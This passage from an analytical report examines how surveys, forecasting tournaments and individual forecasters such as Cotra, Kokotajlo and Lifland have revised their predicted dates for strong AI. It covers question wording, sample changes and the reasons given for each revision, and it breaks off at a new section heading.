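Wording can have far larger effects on small probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 report in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" with examples of other unlikely events for comparison. Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied that this has more to do with the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities than with phrasing in general. That seems right, and a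 median date for strong AI is not a tiny probability, but the example makes it harder to assume that people answering any survey had a number in mind before they were asked.

Surveys can still be compared over time. If a question always adds twenty years to people's answers, the difference between surveys stays the same. Wording alone cannot explain the fall between 2022 and 2023. Even respondents who received the version that produces late dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, while the combined forecast from both versions in 2022 was 37 years.

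But the effect of wording varies between surveys. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If the date for occupations moves by a decade or two, the cause could therefore be whatever changes that gap, rather than a change in what people believe about AI. Comparisons between differently worded surveys are even less reliable. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues changed many of the 2016 questions for their new sample, including the definition of HLMI. They asked when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which should be easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The new sample's date of 2060 might have been later under the old definition.

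### Changed minds and changed samples

Grace and colleagues' surveys cannot directly distinguish researchers changing their minds from a change in who answered. One can still ask whether a change in the sample could be large enough to account for the results.

The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, which might have brought in people with different opinions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar views to those from the original two.

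Nationality, or at least place of education, is the best-documented difference between respondents. In all three surveys, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with degrees from North America. In the regression by Zhang and colleagues, the wait they predicted was roughly 40% shorter, though the same warning about multiple comparisons applies. If the share of respondents with Asian degrees rose by 15 percentage points and the share with North American degrees fell by the same amount, the average predicted wait would fall by about 6%, or a little over two years out of 37. Such a shift might matter for the comparison between 2016 and 2022, but it could not produce a 13-year fall in little more than a year, so most of that fall probably reflects people changing their minds.

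Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented in such surveys. If the same kind of person answers every time, this bias shifts all the dates in the same direction and doesn't affect the changes between surveys. Those changes would be misleading only if the mix of respondents changed, as it would if ChatGPT made enthusiasts more willing to fill in a survey in 2023 than in 2022.

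The period from 2016 to 2019 is harder to interpret, because the panel's predicted date moved later by 14 years and the new sample's by only two. Established researchers might have become more pessimistic while newcomers arrived with earlier dates, in which case comparing the samples would hide a real tendency for experience to move dates later. Everyone's dates might have moved later, with the easier definition hiding part of the change. Or the panel's result might be noise, since it included only 49 people. The last explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but a panel of several hundred could have settled the matter. Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups for longer than three years.

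### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is an attempt to do this. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute first repeated a question from the panel's initial survey in spring 2026.

Panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040 by spreading their probabilities over a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters across the nine months. The experts' average expected level rose from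 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The same people answered each time, so a change in the sample cannot explain the rise. The question is also about a fixed year, so the answers don't move later just because time passes, as median dates do. Nine months without dramatic change should, if anything, have slightly lowered expectations for 2040. The panelists raised them, contrary to what one would expect if following AI closely made people more cautious.

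The rise was modest, however. Almost three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most probable outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. The 264 panelists also saw the same news, so their answers are not independent. The question measures the expected impact of AI by 2040 rather than when strong AI will arrive, so someone could raise her answer without changing the date at which she expects strong AI.

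The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

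These medians are conditional, so they are earlier than the unconditional medians used elsewhere in this report would be for the same beliefs. A person who gave exactly the median expert's answers would put only a 40% chance on agreement by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065, so her unconditional median would be around 2057. The three-year gap between the 2047 from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and LEAP's 2050 therefore doesn't show that the predicted date moved later. The surveys had different respondents and definitions, and only LEAP excluded the possibility that the technology never arrives.

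LEAP's test for arrival is also indirect, because it counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists say it has. This lets the institute settle the question and reward accurate forecasters without deciding whether AGI exists. The drawback is that a panelist has to predict her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. If she thinks they will argue for five years over whether a system qualifies, her best forecast is five years later than the date she expects AGI to arrive. Such arguments are likely. Murphy said that some people thought one of the institute's scenarios for 2030 had already come true in 2025, while others considered it very ambitious.

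That scenario belonged to an earlier LEAP question, which attracted most of the published criticism. Panelists predicted how many of their colleagues would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Bouchard objected that even the slow option included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Without an option for little or no progress, the question might lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected slower progress could still choose "slow". Murphy is right about the instructions, but the descriptions could still have influenced people's expectations.

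Bouchard also objected to how the institute had reported the answers. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard uses the example of a volcano to show that the two figures can differ. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption by 2050 should predict that nearly all volcanologists will then say it has erupted, because they will all know. The institute accepted the objection and, after the blogger titotal took up the same point (later set out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*), corrected its report to say that experts were predicting a share of panelists.

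This error does not affect the 2026 question about AGI, because respondents gave the probability that a majority will agree. It also does not affect the matched answers about 2040, in which panelists gave probabilities for each level.

The next two LEAP surveys didn't cover AGI dates. One covered risks such as global catastrophes and cybercrime. The other covered possible benefits such as longer lives, and its results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The AGI dates of 2050 and 2047 are first answers, so there are no earlier ones from the same people to compare them with. If the institute repeats the question before the project ends, it could compare each panelist's new date with the delay implied by her own 25%, 50% and 75% years. Nobody could make that comparison with similar numbers for the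 49 researchers in 2019.

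## What happens when forecasters study and debate the question

The most direct way to test whether study moves dates is to collect forecasts before and after forecasters study the question. If the experiment lasts only a few months, the passage of time hardly matters. Assuming a constant chance of arrival per unit of time, four months without arrival move the median date four months later, so a shift of several years would have to come from the study itself or from the news.

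### Before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a small study at Harvard, used this design to measure opinions about risk, not dates. It surveyed an audience that had come to hear Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. After a short talk, Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation lasting about 35 minutes. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

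People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about such arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. All these groups had started with similar estimates. Learning about AI risk had made the newcomers more worried, but someone who surveyed the audience only at the end might have concluded that it reassures people, because the better-informed people were by then less worried than the newcomers.

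No second group heard a different speaker, so the study can't separate the effect of learning about a subject from the effect of hearing one person's case. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams, wrote summaries of their arguments, and looked at other teams' predictions in the last of four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

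One question asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives these final medians:

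| Group | Date of advanced AI | 90% range | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Most participants skipped these questions. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. The median date from the nine AI experts who gave one was the same as the median for all experts, who included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Knowledge of AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why the experts' median date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

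The institute's account of these forecasts omits the first-stage medians, so readers cannot tell from it how far or in which direction the median dates moved during the tournament. It does report the change in spread. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. On the question about Bostrom, the standard deviation fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts.

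Some people probably revised their dates, unless those with extreme views dropped out. But the superforecasters could have moved closer together because those with early dates moved later, those with late dates moved earlier, or both. Among five or nine AI experts, one person's revision could account for much of the increase. The tournament therefore provides no evidence that study moves dates either later or earlier.

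In the teams' written summaries, forecasters who expected AI soon pointed to recent progress and to the chance that larger models would keep improving. Those who expected it later thought it would require new breakthroughs, or that data and money would run short. One team traced its disagreement mainly to whether people extended very recent trends or took a longer view that included about 75 years of optimistic predictions.

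Forecasters also cited experts in arguing for both earlier and later dates. In its summary, one team suggested deferring to people such as Ajeya Cotra and Ray Kurzweil, who had long studied the question and named early dates. Other teams thought that experts are usually too optimistic, citing, for example, Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019.

Some of the obstacles the teams found were to meeting the question's conditions rather than to building strong AI. Several forecasters noticed that one system had to meet all four conditions, and that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and never test a system on it. A forecaster who notices this has a good reason to name a later date, even if her opinion of AI has not changed. So even if the first-stage medians turned out to be earlier than the final ones, that would not necessarily show that forecasters had come to think strong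 AI was harder to build.

The wording of the questions mattered a great deal here too. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13%, whereas the answers to the Bostrom question imply about 42% by 2070 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions differ and many more superforecasters answered the later survey, which offered no rewards. But answers within the later survey were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072.

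Debate did little to change forecasts about risk, the topic on which first and last forecasts can be compared. Specialists thought AI was far more dangerous than superforecasters did, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months. Morris, who wrote up the institute's lessons from the tournament, says the institute had expected debate to bring the two groups together. They ended nearly as far apart as they began on the questions where they had disagreed most, such as human extinction caused by AI.

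Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence by the rules of probability. It would be less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. That explanation would apply equally to a predicted date decades away. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions doesn't settle which side should have moved, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

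### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the results suspected that the participants had not studied enough. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many of them had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and had to absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. The institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive exercise. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

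Eleven participants were concerned about AI risk and eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk.

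The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to pay attention. Only one clearly credited a better understanding of the evidence on how often other species died out after humans appeared.

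Ignorance of each other's arguments probably does not explain why the groups stayed so far apart. At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have put them. This is a fairly easy test, as Rosenberg and colleagues recognise, and some participants still felt misunderstood.

### Disagreement about dates and about danger

It would be natural to assume that people who give AI a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe this century think strong AI is a very long way off. The sceptics did not think so, as the group medians show:

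| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

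The first row describes something close to strong AI, and the two groups almost agree about it. If a catastrophe requires such a system, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability in that row gives a rough estimate of the risk once the system exists: 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Disagreement over whether strong AI will arrive this century therefore explains almost none of the gap in risk. The groups may still have disagreed about when in the century it would arrive, since a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median date of 2040 or 2080.

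They clearly disagreed about the dates of later events. The sceptics expected a long delay between machines that can do most cognitive work and machines that run the world. They argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that businesses would take a long time to adopt the technology. Three of the eleven sceptics thought AI would never displace humans as the main force. The sceptics also placed much of the risk after 2100. They gave the very bad outcomes a 7.6% chance before then, compared with 35% for the concerned group, although the two groups' totals over a thousand years were similar.

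The rest of the disagreement was about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced system would very likely develop goals that led it to harm people, while sceptics saw no compelling reason to expect such goals more than any others.

A pilot survey in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found a similar division. Eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, their answers were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. But assuming that progress had sped up did not narrow their disagreement about extreme effects on society, such as disasters on the scale of COVID. People may agree on what evidence would change their timelines long before they agree on how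 dangerous AI is.

For the same reason, a change in someone's estimate of risk doesn't reliably show how her predicted date changed, and the two can even move in opposite directions. One concerned participant thought that if testers found dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, timelines would shorten, but governments would also be more likely to respond adequately. Someone who reasoned this way could move her date earlier without changing her estimate of the risk.

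### Why the participants may have moved so little

The adversarial collaboration was a hard test of persuasion because of who took part. The organisers recruited sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and stayed below that figure through four months of argument. This excluded anyone whom the debate had persuaded to go above 1%. The organisers recruited the concerned group separately, from AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who already knew a lot about AI. The claim about timelines, however, concerns beginners. Newcomers in the Harvard audience moved much more than experts, so a few dozen experienced forecasters are a poor guide to how newcomers would change their dates.

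People may also hold on to a number they have defended in front of others. The organisers sorted participants into two camps, and a sceptic who went from 0.1% to 2% would have left the range they had picked her for. Nobody measured how strong this pressure was. Some participants may have had good reasons not to change their estimates, because they had already heard most of the arguments. But many also relied on the opinions of people they trusted. The median concerned participant's estimate would have dropped from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own, while the median sceptic's would not have changed.

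The choice of material matters most when people know little. The sceptics' median barely changed after 80 hours of work, even though their extra reading and the experts they questioned mainly presented the case for concern. An hour at Harvard raised the average estimate of people with little prior knowledge by 12 percentage points. If a beginners' course consisted mostly of essays on how fast AI is improving, the dates participants gave at the end would probably reflect the reading list more than anything they had worked out about how hard the problem is.

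The other difficulty is that news can change forecasts during an exercise. During the XPT, one team noted that the date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved 15 years earlier in recent months after a series of impressive new models. Even if the tournament's median dates did move earlier, the new models could have been the cause. To remove the effect of news, researchers would need a comparison group that answers the same questions on the same days without studying in between, and none of the three exercises had one.

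None of the three linked hours of study to a change in dates either. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded the hours, but their figures for when AI will displace humans come from a single survey, which a participant suggested during the project. Without an earlier answer from the same people, we can't tell whether the sceptics settled on 2450 during their 80 hours of study or already held that date when they began.

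A proper test would also need many more people. Suppose studying the question changes each person's estimated probability of strong AI by 2050 by a different amount, and these changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average change of five points. They would need about 140 people per reading list to detect a five-point difference between the effects of two lists.

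## Forecasters who revised their own dates for AI

A few forecasters have published dates for AI several times and explained why they changed them. Their records can show whether a date moved because of new events, a better model, or a change in what the forecaster was predicting.

### Early forecasters

In a 1959 lecture, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. He may not have changed his mind between the two predictions, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which is a much harder goal than a useful artificial brain.

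Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. He seems to have learned that the work was harder than he had thought, which fits the claim that beginners underestimate the difficulty. But he did not give a new date, so it is unclear how much later his estimate moved.

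The roboticist Hans Moravec moved his date earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the human brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and expected a personal computer to reach that speed by 2030. Ten years later he had raised the requirement to 100 trillion, but computers had been improving faster than he had assumed, so he now expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. Both dates were for hardware only.

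Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to the beginner in the claim, because he started writing about the singularity when he was very young. He guessed early on that it would arrive between about 2008 and 2015, and he widened this range to 2005 to 2020 so that an arrival outside it seemed unlikely. He also wrote that 2005 was a target, not a projection, and that he might reach it with a hundred million dollars a year. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He was disavowing his opinions in general and gave no new date, so it isn't clear how much of the change was about timelines.

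In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing people in conversation that it is human. He gave the same date in 2024. If he had assumed a constant hazard, meaning the same chance each year that a machine would pass if none had yet, with a median of 2029, then 25 years without success would have moved his median to 2054. Keeping the date makes sense only if he had put almost no probability on success in those years, or if other evidence happened to offset the delay.

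### How Cotra's model reached the 2050s

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2020 that lets readers see which assumptions produced her date. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More precisely, it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

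The model estimates when someone could afford to train such a system:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computing power of a human brain, adjusted for how long the AI has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Another was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight, which produced a probability distribution over the requirement.
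2. Reduce the requirement each year, because researchers find more efficient algorithms.
3. Estimate how much computation a dollar buys. Cotra started at 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and doubled the figure about every two and a half years.
4. Estimate how much the largest project would spend in each year.
5. For each year, find the probability that the requirement is no larger than the amount someone could buy.

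In symbols,

P(transformative AI is affordable by year Y) = P(requirement in Y ≤ spending in Y × FLOP per dollar in Y)

The median date, the year in which this probability reaches 50%, fell in the early 2050s. Cotra allowed for a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would fail without an astronomical amount of computation. Her own beliefs were close to the model's results, although she said they varied a lot from day to day.

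Her opinion had already moved in both directions as she worked on the model. She first took early dates seriously when technical advisers argued that a brain-sized AI model might be enough and would become affordable within a couple of decades. When she examined the argument in 2019, she found that the advisers disagreed about how much training such a model would need, and she became more sceptical. Several readers of her draft, including some who expected AI late, then thought she had given too little weight to the cheaper kinds of training, so she increased it.

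### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In 2020, she had given it a 15% chance by 2036.

The most important change was in what kind of system Cotra thought would first meet her definition of transformative AI, which stayed the same. She had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would transform the world nearly as quickly, because the resulting systems could soon build better ones that automated the rest. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them.

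This also affected her training estimate. She had thought that a transformative system would need to learn complicated new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require long and expensive training. An AI that writes code for AI research could probably do without this ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that a brain-sized language model, trained much like GPT-3, would be enough. She made this change because she decided the ability might not be necessary at first, not because she had seen evidence that training it would cost less than she had thought.

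She also corrected her figure for computation per dollar in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of almost ten. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold correction moves the date earlier by less than two years. In other changes, she took into account that profits from early AI products could fund more research and that AI could help with that research.

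Cotra attributed her revision largely to thinking more and talking with people, and less to events in the world. Larger models had kept improving, but she had expected this, so it raised her confidence only modestly. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted.

Cotra's revision is therefore a fairly clear case of a forecaster moving her date earlier because of further study. But she did not say how many years each change contributed, and she could have picked up other people's opinions, as well as their arguments, in conversation. She noticed that most people around her believed in early dates, and that she kept hearing her dates were too late but almost never that they were too early. She also suspected that she was reluctant to make a large revision because it would make her earlier work look less reasonable.

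### What the model got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed. AI has improved mainly through more computation, and spending has grown about as quickly as she expected. The choice of anchors mattered little, because the results barely change if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days.

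Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms made training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data suggest about 200%, which cuts the computation required to a third each year. She and Davidson, who built a later version of the model, expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and just under ten at the faster one. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between the two rates on a logarithmic scale.

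Cotra had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot measure progress on a transformative system that does not exist yet, and because training such a system might require progress on several separate problems. These were sensible concerns, but they moved her estimate further from the later data. Even 68% would have been much too low, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy task that researchers have worked on for years.

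She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other. More study might not have helped, because there was almost no other research on the question in 2020. When John Crox put figures from the research group Epoch into Davidson's version of the model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The retrospective's verdict that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late is provisional, because it compares her date with current forecasts, not with the arrival of transformative AI. The case that she was too confident is stronger, because her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date most forecasters now consider the median. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, had pointed out that one reason was the model's use of single values, instead of ranges, for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve.

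### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left an even longer record. They are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

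Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. Both dates are rough because he had published only the probability that AGI would arrive by 2040, which rose from 30% to 40%. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how AI turns out, would come by 2030. That point could come before AGI, so some of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may come from the change of milestone.

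Kokotajlo's median then fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there until January 2025. By January 2026 it was December 2030. If "2027" is taken as the middle of that year, his median moved about three and a half years later in one year. The passage of time explains one year of this under a constant hazard, or two under the uncertain hazard with shape 1. Kokotajlo gave other reasons for the rest. In February 2025 he was persuaded by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap that would remain between AI mastering the benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that it convinced him because the gains from training larger models had recently slowed. In November he added that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

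In 2021, Lifland started with a median forecast of 2060, which he had adjusted because he assumed that AI safety work attracts people who expect early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of general knowledge. In 2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. By the end of that year he had moved to 2032, after early versions of a new forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI systems did better than he expected on a test of AI research skills.

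After moving his date earlier in 2024, better modelling moved it later in 2025. His median went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, after the team corrected errors in its model and a study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. It reached 2035 in November, when he saw the first results of a replacement model.

### Four revisions in a year

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models it replaced, which were published with *AI 2027*. This was in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The authors' own dates moved by less, because Lifland had never fully trusted the earlier models. Those models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he had said 2030.

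Forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

They based these dates largely on METR's time horizons, which measure AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. New AI systems and a revised version of the measure suggested that the horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because the newest model from the AI company Anthropic had impressed him.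 That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so over a third of his revision came from a judgement about what coding requires rather than from the measured trend.

The August update introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

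log2(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the slower rate partly because he respected other researchers' opinions.

Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder, which drew on several methods, moved to November 2027, and Lifland's moved to January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same answer, but the authors concede in a note that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. They had also changed the question. From August on, they forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, while it was unclear whether their earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing it down. Excluding such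 delays makes a forecast date earlier even if the forecasters have learned nothing new about AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see most of the same evidence, but their ranges are very different. In August, Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it the same chance of arriving by October 2070.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave new evidence about the pace of AI progress more weight than their model. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance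 of a speed-up that large by November. The December 2025 forecast had assumed that AI would help little with research before it could fully automate coding, which did much to push the forecast later. That assumption now looked wrong.

All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" by 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed. This is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

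They could not yet explain why their model had been wrong, but they checked the result with several simple extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028. Several of these extrapolations use the METR estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many people who revised their dates that month were correcting an earlier failure to update, because AI companies had already been describing the acceleration. If so, some of the shift was a predictable correction and not a response to news. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

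### Reports that compare different dates

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. He had, but the AI Futures Project complained that the articles got the size of the change wrong. The articles treated 2027 as the old forecast, although it was the authors' mode (the single most likely year) and their medians were later. They then compared 2027 with a median or with the new model's output. Some also presented dates calculated with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's opinion.

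The mode and median of a forecast can be many years apart. *Updating my AI timelines*, a post from late 2022, gave a mode of around 2035 and a median of 2047 for transformative AI. A reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would show the predicted date moving about twelve years later, even though the forecast had not changed.

Comparing different milestones can also hide a real change. Between August and November, Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher moved earlier by about a year. But his August median for an automated coder was November 2027, and in November the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who treated both as dates for "superhuman AI" would see almost no movement.

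### Patel and Erdil

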